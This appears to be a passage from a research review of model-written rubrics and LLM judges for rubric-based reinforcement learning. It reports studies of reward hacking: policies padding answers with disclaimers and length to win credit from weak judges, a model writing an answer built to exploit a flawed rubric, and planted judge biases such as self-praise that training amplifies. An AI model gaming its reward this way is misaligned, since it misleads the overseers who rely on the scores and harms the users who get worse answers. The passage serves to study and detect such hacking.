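Kawabata and Sugawara also read 80 rubrics from the trained generator and 80 from the original, without knowing which was which. With training, the share of rubrics with no errors rose from 35.0% to 52.5%, and the share missing an important requirement fell from 21.3% to 10.0%. But the share with unnecessary requirements rose from 12.5% to 18.8%, evidently because training a generator to separate two answers encourages it to invent distinctions.

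The preference labels, which come from AI feedback in UltraFeedback, determine what counts as misleading. The method protects against rubrics that disagree with the labels, but it can't detect a mistake the rubrics and labels share.

### Matching the wording and matching the scores

*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compared model-written rubrics with physicians' rubrics in wording and effect. Qwen3-14B wrote rubrics for 300 HealthBench prompts. In some versions it was first given 20 examples of physicians' rubrics, chosen at random or taken from similar prompts, and in others it had been trained on physicians' rubrics.

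A program compared the rubrics' wording by matching each criterion with the most similar one in the other rubric and measuring how many words they shared. To compare the rubrics' effect on scores, a small judge model scored one human-written answer per prompt under both. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores.

| How the model wrote its rubrics | Word overlap (0 to 1) | Correlation of scores |
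|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 0.231 | 0.426 |
| With random examples | 0.293 | 0.466 |
| With examples from similar prompts | 0.331 | 0.545 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.311 | 0.457 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.311 | 0.331 |

Examples from similar prompts worked best on both measures. Reinforcement learning, with a reward that gave the most weight to similarity with the physicians' rubrics, made the wording more similar than prompting alone did. But the resulting scores agreed with the physicians' scores less than those of any other version. This result comes from one training setup and a judge with only 4 billion parameters, but it shows that a rubric can resemble an expert's without producing similar scores.

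One of the printed rubrics shows how this can happen. In the prompt, a woman in labour at a rural health post without a surgical unit asks what to do if there are complications. The rubric that Qwen3-14B wrote from the prompt alone has ten criteria, five of which have the wrong sign. For example, it deducts 4 points from an answer that "does not downplay the urgency". The positive criteria add up to 17 points and the negative ones to −17, so an answer that did everything right would score zero.

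Changing the signs would greatly change the scores, even with the same criteria. The sign error may be common, because the average score was −0.035 under rubrics written from the prompt alone, compared with 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics. When the model also saw examples from similar prompts, the average rose to 0.408. The examples may therefore have helped partly by showing the model how negative points work, rather than by teaching it medicine.

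Two rubrics can also give similar scores without sharing criteria. One might reward listing the warning signs of a serious illness, and another might reward saying when to go to hospital. If the same answers tend to do both, the rubrics will rank them similarly. Training on only one of the rubrics can end this agreement, because the model can learn to do what that rubric rewards without doing the other.

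Criteria that read well can still produce unreliable scores. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) used a framework called GER-Eval to test models that design and apply their own criteria. The models reliably wrote understandable criteria suited to the task and applied them consistently. But results were less consistent between models, and scoring was less reliable on tasks that required factual knowledge. GPT-4o was better than open models such as Llama at writing criteria that worked across models.

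### Evidence that model-written rubrics can improve

The best evidence in favour of model-written rubrics comes from Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*. They try to fix omissions by testing draft rubrics on answers. (All four researchers work for Handshake AI, and they designed both the method and its tests.)

The method starts with five answers from a strong model and three from a weak one, then builds a rubric in three stages:

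1. A model drafts five rubrics. The program keeps the one whose criteria most favour the strong model's answers over the weak model's.
2. The model adds criteria from the discarded drafts and for any requirements in the prompt that the rubric doesn't cover. It also writes deliberately bad answers, and an answer meant to meet every criterion so far. A reviewer model that can't see the rubric looks for faults in these answers, and the faults become new criteria.
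3. The program removes criteria that the weak model's answers meet clearly more often than the strong model's. It also removes any that a model thinks an evasive or weak answer could meet.

The second and third stages then repeat. Writing an answer that meets the whole rubric and then looking for its remaining faults is a sensible way to find what the rubric omits, though it will miss any fault the reviewer model also overlooks.

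Tkachenko and colleagues had eight models answer each task. GPT-5 mini scored the answers once with the model-written rubric and once with the experts' rubric, and the researchers compared the two rankings. For the full method, the correlation between them averaged 0.428 over four benchmarks, compared with 0.393 for the best rival method and 0.364 for the draft chosen in the first stage. All three used GPT-5.1 to write the rubrics. The method and its main rivals also received expert material on two of the benchmarks: human-written answers for HealthBench and experts' reasoning for PRBench.

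A correlation of 0.428 still means that many answers are ranked differently. Two experts would also disagree to some extent, so the correlation between two independently written expert rubrics would be a better target than 1. These figures aren't comparable with those in *RubricRAG*, because Dhole and Agichtein correlated scores across prompts, while Tkachenko and colleagues compared rankings of several answers to the same prompt.

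The method could also select criteria biased towards GPT-5.1, which both wrote the rubrics and supplied the "strong" answers. The program selected criteria that GPT-5.1's answers tended to meet. For example, if GPT-5.1 tended to add long caveats and the weak model didn't, a criterion rewarding long caveats would be likely to be selected. The improved agreement with expert rubrics suggests that this bias isn't the main effect, but doesn't rule it out.

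Improving the ranking can also mean removing safeguards. In one example, a user asks whether to give over-the-counter medicine to a friend who has eaten peanuts and whose throat is swelling. The final stage removed a criterion against telling the user that the emergency can be managed safely at home, because an evasive answer could meet it. After this and other removals, the correlation with the experts' ranking of the answers rose from 0.42 to 0.93. The criterion probably did little to separate answers that all called for an ambulance, but in training it would penalise a policy that started giving false reassurance.

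Tkachenko and colleagues also tested their method on *RubricBench*, where it was right 59.8% of the time on the 1,760 of 3,441 comparisons in which the two answers' scores differed by more than 0.10. If it did no better than chance on the rest, its overall accuracy would be about 55%, close to the 54.6% that Zhang and colleagues found for GPT-5.1. This comparison is rough because the two groups used different judges. Newer models may write better rubrics, but extra refinement doesn't seem to have closed the gap for GPT-5.1.

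### Training a better policy

The Rubricon researchers also trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts, once with their rubrics and once with those of the best rival method. On 500 other prompts, graded with physicians' rubrics, the policy trained with Rubricon's rubrics scored 0.739 and the other scored 0.708. The Rubricon-trained policy also scored higher when two other judge models graded the same answers, which makes it less likely that it had only learned to produce answers that one judge model rates highly.

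Tkachenko and colleagues report how much the difference varies between prompts, but not whether it would hold if they repeated the training. They also don't compare these policies with one trained on physicians' rubrics, although they trained on such rubrics to choose their settings. The result supports Rubricon over one alternative but doesn't show how close it comes to expert rubrics. They recommend that experts always review and improve the generated rubrics.

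On HealthBench, Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics written by GPT-4o trained a policy almost as well as rubrics written by physicians. This is compatible with the large gap on *RubricBench*. A model's rubrics can improve a policy's answers to most medical questions even if they reward the wrong behaviour when a request is impossible or lacks essential information. Such cases have little effect on an average over all prompts unless they are common, whereas Zhang and colleagues looked for difficult cases.

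## What happens to quality when a model is trained against a rubric

A rubric that ranks existing answers well can still fail in training, where the model changes its answers in whatever way raises the score. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, point out that misapplied criteria only add noise when the answers are fixed, but a model learning from the scores has an incentive to exploit any systematic mistake.

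Suppose a rubric scores 98 out of 100 sampled answers exactly as a doctor would, but gives full marks to the other two, which are poor answers that list every treatment anyone has ever tried. Only 4% of pairs include either of these two, so a test of how often the rubric picks the better answer in random pairs would show at least 96% accuracy. But training makes such lists more common because they score well. Once they make up half of the answers, about half of all pairs consist of a poor answer and a sound one, and the rubric may get nearly all of those wrong.

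In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for such answers without training a policy. They collected 169 tasks in which the supplied evidence doesn't support the conclusion the question demands. One task asks for a single percentage for how likely ivermectin is to prevent certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the documents report no prevention trials. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet awarded 20 points for "0.0%", treating the lack of trials as proof that the drug has no effect. Claude Opus then wrote an answer designed to score well, which gave 0.0% and received 100 points out of 100. An honest answer explaining that the evidence gives no such figure received 36.

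Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 of these tasks. Depending on the model, a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one on 8 to 26% of tasks. On 45 especially difficult tasks, Qin and colleagues also told three of the models to reward faithful use of the evidence. Their failure rates fell from 36%, 42% and 67% to 22%, 36% and 49%. Rubrics based on the researchers' own account of what the evidence permits had no failures on the same 45 tasks.

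A strong model that can read the rubric will find the rubric's weaknesses faster than a policy that receives only scores. Ordinary training may not find the same weaknesses.

### Training with a weak judge

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection. They ran the training twice for each subject, changing only the judge, with GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. Every 25 steps, a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded answers to 300 test prompts, but its grades were not used in training.

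They measured reward hacking with an exploitation rate, which is the share of newly earned credit that the whole panel rejects:

$$E(t)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,N_k(t)\,J_k(t)}{\sum_k w_k\,N_k(t)}$$

The sums cover every criterion for every test prompt, and $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. $N_k(t)$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at checkpoint $t$ but did not at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. $J_k(t)$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If the policy gains new credits worth 100 points and all three panel members reject 40 points' worth, the rate is 40%.

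| Subject and training judge | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 15 to 21%, with no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 19 to 28%, with no upward trend |

When the researchers repeated the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again rose by about 25 percentage points. The larger policies scored higher with the panel, but they were no less prone to this kind of hacking.

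The rate can also rise because the policy is making fewer real improvements. Suppose it gains 60 sound credits and 40 wrong ones between two checkpoints, and later gains 20 sound ones and 40 wrong ones. The rate rises from 40% to 67%, although the number of wrong credits is the same. At 67%, training is mostly reinforcing mistakes, whether the rate rose because wrong credits increased or because sound ones decreased.

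The damage also appeared on HealthBench, an outside benchmark. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from the untrained model's 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. By these scores, the hacking erased about a fifth of the gain, though the paper says a quarter. The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a newer policy, Qwen3-8B, and the same weak judge. The team used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge to grade answers to prompts from other benchmarks. In medicine, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46%, and late in training every answer ran to the length limit. This confirmation is useful but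 not fully independent, since both teams used RubricHub and come mainly from Scale AI, which supplies training data.

Mahmoud and colleagues had models classify the causes of 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit. In 36% of cases, the judge gave full credit when the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it credited something the answer implied but did not state, and in 29% it accepted a related topic or concept in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Rubric authors could prevent many errors of the first kind by putting only one requirement in each criterion.

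### A better judge and worse answers

The strong judge's results in medicine matter most for model-written criteria, because most of its verdicts were sound. A panel of three models compared answers from the trained and untrained models on 500 prompts. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without them. Excluding ties, using the rubrics changed the panel's preference from the untrained model to the trained one on 304 of 432 prompts.

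Without the rubrics, the panel rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Using a stronger judge during training reduced the decline in quality. The overall rating given by GPT-5.4 fell by 2.26 points in medicine with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. But even in the best case, science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric.

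### What the rubrics rewarded

Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is the balance of the rubrics. 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% penalised faults. Almost half of the weight was for stating specific facts. Another 8.4% was for safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer.

The policy changed as expected from these weights. It earned 42.5% of the presence-based weight, up from 27.6%, with the largest gain on disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Its score on criteria that penalise faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

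Longer answers also contained more false claims. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the presence-based criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims (correlation 0.20), but the correlation with the share of claims that were incorrect was about zero. The extra errors therefore seem to come mainly from making more claims, not from each claim being less reliable. They still matter because a patient may act on any one of them, but this pattern suggests that training should discourage overlong answers as well as improve the policy's medical knowledge.

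These results are correlations, which the researchers say don't establish a cause. They suggest testing the explanation directly by retraining with different weights or added targeted penalties.

HealthBench offers some further support, because its physician-written rubrics put more weight on faults. On 33% of its prompts without ties, the rubrics favoured the trained model while the judges without rubrics favoured the untrained one, compared with 70% before. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. But the trained model had still learned from the model-written rubrics, and its answers to these prompts were shorter, so the smaller disagreement may come from the prompts as well as from the physicians' rubrics.

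### How far to trust the panel

The judges without the rubric still had detailed instructions. They had to rate conciseness, score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, and rate factual correctness by the number of false claims, not their share. These standards are sensible for medical advice, but they make judges more likely to prefer the shorter answer. A reader who values thoroughness might prefer the trained model's answers more often.

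Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel with medical and science experts, but only on whether answers met individual criteria. On a measure of agreement where 100 is perfect, the panel members scored 79 to 81. The strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did as well with 80, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The answers came from older models that hadn't trained on these rubrics, so the comparison can't show how reliably any of the judges would grade answers shaped by that training. It also didn't test whether experts would share the panel's overall preferences. Having doctors choose between the trained and untrained models' answers, without seeing the rubrics, would test this.

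Qin and colleagues show that the measured failure rate can depend heavily on which model is used as the reference. They kept 45 rubrics, the answers and their scores fixed, and changed only the model that judged whether each answer went beyond the evidence. The failure rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other two models also flagged every failure that Claude Opus 5 found, so counting only the failures flagged by all three would have given 33.3%. The exploitation rate also requires all three panel members to agree, which makes it a cautious estimate, but errors they share could still push it up or down.

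Mahmoud and colleagues also had only enough computing power for one training run per setting. The large differences between judges are unlikely to be luck, because they appeared in two subjects. Smaller differences, such as the step at which quality peaks, could change in another run.

### Deciding when to stop

If quality rises before it falls, a developer could stop training near the peak. The training judge's scores don't show where that peak is, since the weak judge's scores kept rising almost to the end of training. Having three frontier models grade every checkpoint works better but is expensive.

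Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, the policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then calculate how likely the same policy would be to write those answers with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}\big[\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y\mid x,C)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $C$ is the rubric, and $y$ is an answer written with the rubric provided. The log-probabilities are averages per token (a word or piece of a word). If the average is −1.4 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.5. A gap closer to zero means that the policy's answers without the rubric have become more like those it writes when given the rubric.

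In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of when that score did. In the weak-judge medical runs at three model sizes, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13 points out of 100 on the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the training judge's peak. The gap is therefore an accurate signal, although it made only a small difference here.

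This signal can't detect faults in the rubric. Its target answers come from a policy following that rubric, so they may be just as long and contain just as many errors the rubric doesn't penalise. With the strong judge in medicine, the gap kept improving up to the final checkpoint, even though the judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model to that checkpoint.

### Planting a bias in the judge

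In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when reward hacking starts or which of a judge's biases caused it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built CHERRL, a test environment that adds a known bias to the judge. One judge scores the answer against the rubric, and another adds 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature. The features were particular words, a certain layout, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. For example, an answer that deserves 0.4 but contains self-praise would receive 0.9 and beat an answer without self-praise that scores 0.8.

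Qwen3-4B was trained with each of the four biases, once on medical prompts and once on instruction-following prompts. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. In the other two, the policy may have produced the rewarded feature too rarely for training to reinforce it. A run without hacking therefore doesn't prove that the judge is sound, since hacking might still appear in a longer run.

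When hacking began depended on how the feature related to quality early in training. Hacking began early when the feature was about as common in good answers as in poor ones. Self-praise was much rarer in good answers than in poor ones, and hacking began only after more than 450 steps. This pattern comes from just six runs, but a policy plausibly takes longer to learn a behavior that also lowers its rubric score.

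Hacking that began late in training was no milder than hacking that began early. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. Training with the self-praise bias instead lowered the score to 36.1, while the two other biases that led to hacking there gave 44.4 and 43.2. Self-praise also did the most damage on a test of instruction following, where the model scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 after training without a planted bias.

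Wang and colleagues knew roughly when each run went wrong, so they could also test ways of detecting the hacking. Their detector is an AI agent that reads the training logs, compares early answers with late ones, and looks for a feature that has spread among high-scoring answers. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and overall scores, but not to the planted bias. The best version found hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of when the hacking started was off from the reference point by an average of 20 steps. The best general-purpose coding agent was off by 33 steps, and monitors that examined one step at a time found hacking in only three runs.

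All six runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm. Each run also had a single, fairly conspicuous bias. In the medical experiment, the growing length of the answers would be easy to spot in a log, but deciding whether it was a fault would require a standard that wasn't in the rubric. The detector also doesn't fix the reward.

### Changing the reward

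*Rubric Dropout* tries to make reward hacking harder by ignoring a random part of the rubric at each training step. It scores all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them, but no criterion is guaranteed to be rewarded at every step.

Randomly dropping about half of the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's average score late in training, as graded by the stronger judge, from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The best scores during training hardly changed in medicine and improved by about 2 points in science. Quality still declined after the peak, by 16.4 points in science instead of 21.5. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop training. It can't make up for criteria that are missing from the full rubric.

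Yang, Guo and colleagues also tried giving more weight to criteria that separated the policy's current answers. This did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, with a medical score of 27.0% late in training. They think it concentrates training on the criteria the policy is learning to game. The self-evolving methods described earlier may have the same problem, because they reward the generator for criteria that separate answers.

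Another way to reduce wrong credits is to have the judge assess fewer criteria. Yu, Wang and colleagues did this for questions about images. When a criterion has a definite value, such as a date or a position, a model extracts that value from the answer without seeing the correct value, and a program compares the two. A model judges only the remaining criteria. Compared with training on final answers alone, the full method raised average scores on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data. Program checks can't help with criteria that have no definite value, such as many of those in medical rubrics.

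*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a system for repairing omissions in a rubric before training begins. A model writes a poor answer that meets every criterion in the draft rubric. If a quality judge confirms the fault, another agent revises the rubric to catch it, and the cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, the draft checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

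Rubrics from this process picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt and 74.0% for the best rival method. Writing out the bad answers was important, because accuracy was only 71.7% when the model just described possible faults and 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberately including a fault. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the improvement came from changing what they checked.

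The team then trained three small models on 2,000 prompts, and RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though often by a small margin. Qwen3-4B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 40.0% before training to 42.4%, compared with 42.2% for the best rival. Qwen2.5-3B's rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best rival.

The policies did better even after adjusting for length and formatting, which policies often inflate to gain reward. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this indirect evidence that the method reduces reward hacking. But GPT-4.1 judged the final answers, and the main results don't show whether quality fell while the training reward was still rising.

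In the main experiments, one model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, wrote the faulty answers, confirmed the faults, and revised and reviewed the rubrics, so any error it can't detect will probably remain after every round. Experts could test for this by writing some of the faulty answers themselves and checking how many still get full marks under the revised rubrics.

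## Whether models can check one another's criteria

Developers can use other models to catch faults that a single model misses. But even if several judges from different companies apply a criterion in the same way, it may still need human review, because the judges can make the same mistakes or share an interpretation of the criterion that people don't.

### Judges that grade their own answers

A judge may give its own answers high scores because they are good. To account for this, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used two benchmarks on which a program can check every criterion. IFEval contains instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems with tests for the code. The researchers turned each instruction and test into a yes/no criterion. Twelve models wrote answers, and the same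 twelve judged whether the answers met the criteria. The program's results show which verdicts were wrong, whichever model wrote the answer.

Pombal and colleagues measured how often each judge wrongly passed criteria that an answer had failed. They divided the judge's rate for its own answers by its rate for answers from unrelated models. A judge that wrongly passes 12% of its own failures and 8% of the others' has a ratio of 1.5. On LiveCodeBench, six of the twelve judges had ratios above 1.5, and GPT-5's was about 20. On IFEval, eleven judges had ratios above 1, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

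GPT-5's ratio is less alarming than it looks, because GPT-5 was the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It rarely passed other models' faulty code, so even a modest error rate on its own code produces a large ratio. Its failures may also be subtler than those of weaker models. But when the researchers grouped answers by how hard they were to judge, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. Favouritism is one possible cause, but a model that misunderstands a problem while writing the code may also misunderstand it again while checking.

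No program can check the physicians' criteria in HealthBench, so Pombal and colleagues compared each judge with the majority vote of five large models from different families. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, they found that Gemma 3 4B, a very small model that few developers would choose as a judge, gave itself nearly 11 points out of 100 more than the vote did. GPT-5 gave itself between 4 and 5 points more, which could still change the order of leading models. GPT-5 may have deserved some of those extra points, since it could have noticed merits that the five models missed, but only doctors' verdicts could settle this. The two Llama judges were less generous to themselves than to others.

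Taking a majority vote of five judges, one per model family, reduced the bias. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio fell from about 20 to 4.2 for GPT-5's answers and from 1.8 to 1.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On IFEval, none of the individual reductions was significant. Some bias survives voting because the judges share errors. Even on tests that every model had failed, where "fail" is always the right verdict, the judges tended to pass the same answers.

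In all these experiments, the criteria came from people or existing tests. If a judge wrote self-serving criteria, voting on the verdicts wouldn't correct the bias, because the other judges would be applying the same criteria.

### How many independent opinions a panel has

Judges from different companies might be expected to make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this on pairs of answers with a known better one. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. This correlation is 0 if one judge's errors reveal nothing about another's, and 1 if the judges always fail on the same pairs. A standard formula converts it into an equivalent number of independent judges:

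$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. For these three judges, the result is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula measures how much evidence the votes contain and doesn't predict the panel's accuracy, but the majority vote was only about a point more accurate than the average judge.

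Adding weaker judges makes a panel more varied. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six frontier models, the panel went from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, and its accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. That was still below the 93.3% from GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found even more overlap among nine judges from seven model families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and 100 people had labelled each item. By the same formula, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and matched the human majority on 90.9% of those. Unanimous verdicts from independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have matched it practically every time.

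The best single judge did about as well as the full panel on this dataset and clearly better on two others. But a developer would need human labels to know which judge to use, because the best one was Qwen3-32B on one dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another.

Neither study tested rubrics, and sentence pairs on which people disagree may be unusually hard for models. The results still matter for interpreting work such as that of Mahmoud and colleagues, who measured reward hacking with a panel of three frontier models, because three rejections from such a panel are probably weaker evidence than three independent rejections.

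### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

Disagreement between judges may reveal where a rubric is unclear. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether models can use such disagreement to repair a rubric without human labels. Three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite were the judges, and Claude Opus 5.5 edited the rubrics. The original rubrics were the instructions that human annotators had used on datasets of news summaries (SummEval), medical conversations (HealthBench) and chat replies (USR).

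The procedure has four main steps:

1. The editor splits each rubric into separate clauses, except on HealthBench, which already has 34 criteria.
2. The judges apply every clause to a fifth of the data, and a program counts how often each pair of judges disagrees.
3. The program selects the most disputed clauses, up to five for each quality being scored and never more than half of them.
4. The editor rewrites each selected clause after reading the cases that split the judges and the reasons they gave. Where possible, it adds examples that all five judges passed or failed.

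The judges then scored the remaining data with the new rubric. To check whether choosing the disputed clauses mattered, Han and Kim also had the editor rewrite the same number of randomly chosen clauses it hadn't selected. Any rewrite that adds detail might increase agreement, and this control shows how much of the gain comes from added detail alone.

They measured agreement between judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. If judges disagree on 20% of verdicts and chance would produce 50%, alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. On a five-point scale, larger differences count for more. They measured agreement with people using a different statistic on each dataset, so values in the middle column below can be compared only within a row.

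| Dataset | Change in agreement between judges | Change in agreement with people | Agreement between judges, relative to random edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | −0.007 | +0.074 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | −0.023 | +0.003 |
| USR | +0.027 | +0.005 | +0.007 |

Only the two gains in agreement between judges on SummEval met the standard the researchers had set in advance. Targeted edits raised alpha there from 0.577 to 0.646, while random edits barely changed it, so disagreement between judges did show which clauses were worth clarifying. But the experiment detected no improvement in the judges' agreement with experts. The 95% interval for the change, −0.037 to 0.021, allows for a small improvement or a somewhat larger decline. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly higher after random edits than after targeted ones, but these differences could be due to chance.

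Suppose a clause requires a summary to "cover the important points", and some judges look for the main event while others count facts. The editor rewrites the clause to require at least three key facts, and the judges now agree. If the experts cared about the main event, the rewrite has led the judges who shared their reading to abandon it. The editor can tell from the judges' votes that the clause has two readings, but not which one the experts had in mind.

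The null results on HealthBench are less informative because the editor changed only 5 of the 34 criteria, which affected 15% of the test items, and had no suitable examples to add. Another limitation is that an editor from the Claude family may write clauses that Claude judges interpret alike. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain on SummEval, since agreement also rose among the three small judges, which came from three different companies.

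Han and Kim recommend using disagreement among judges to find unclear clauses, and a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. No statistic based only on the judges' votes can distinguish a correct consensus from a shared mistake.

### Agreement in a different direction from people

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared agreement between judges with agreement between people. They treat each judge's scores as an arrow and measure the angle between it and the arrow for people's scores. Suppose people and two judges score four answers:

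| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Judge A | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Judge B | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Every row has an average of 3. Subtracting it leaves (1, 1, −1, −1) for people, (1, 0, 0, −1) for Judge A and (0, 1, −1, 0) for Judge B. The angle is

$$\theta=\arccos|r|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between two rows. Each judge has a correlation of 0.71 with people, so the angle is 45°. An angle of 0° would mean that the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 90° that they are unrelated.

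Averaging Judges A and B gives (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), which points in the same direction as people's scores. The angle falls to 0° because the two judges make different errors. If both judges had scored like Judge A, their average would still be 45° away from people's scores, and adding more judges like them would not change that.

Only five of the study's 42 judges scored the benchmark for which three people had separately rated every answer. That benchmark covers everyday questions in eight Indian languages. To compare people and judges fairly, the researchers measured each person's angle to the average of the other two people, and each judge's angle to that same average.

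| Quality scored | Correlation between judges | Correlation between people | Correlation between judges and people | Angle, one judge | Angle, one person | Angle, five judges averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 75.4° | 64.4° | 67.6° |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 73.1° | 63.8° | 65.5° |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 60.7° | 56.4° | 51.2° |

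On the first two qualities, the model judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% as high as the agreement between people. On task quality, which depends on verifiable requirements, the judges' agreement with people was 88% as high. A developer who saw only the correlations between judges could not tell that the judges matched people less well on the first two qualities.

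Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the contrast to whether a quality is subjective or verifiable. This explanation is plausible but needs testing on more rubrics. They include only one verifiable quality, and they count hallucinations as subjective even though one can often check whether a claim is invented.

Their results for averaging are also more encouraging than their conclusion suggests. On the subjective qualities, one judge fell 9 to 11 degrees short of a single person, while five judges together fell only about 2 to 3 degrees short. The researchers extrapolate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would stay about 1 to 2 degrees short. Such a panel might be an acceptable substitute for one human rater, though a group of people would also do better than one person.

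Agreement was much lower on a second benchmark, which covers medical advice in three Indian languages. When the judges chose the better of two answers, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.445 with one another and 0.128 with people. The published labels combine the judgments of 15 annotators without showing how well they agreed, and noisy labels may account for part of the gap. Training three open models on human labels made them use more of the scoring scale, but raised their average correlation with people only from 0.08 to about 0.13.

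### Discarding unclear criteria

Model judges can match experts at applying specific criteria written by experts. On 101 legal and financial tasks in *PRBench*, Cohen's kappa between the judge o4-mini and the experts was 0.603, compared with 0.589 between two experts. GPT-4.1 did equally well, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse, at 0.535. This is good evidence that some models can replace a second expert in applying such criteria, but the comparison doesn't test whether they can tell which criteria belong in the rubric.

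Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, used agreement between judges to choose which criteria to keep. Their filter estimates how consistently judges apply a criterion:

$$\hat q=\frac{1+n_{\text{agree}}}{2+n_{\text{total}}}$$

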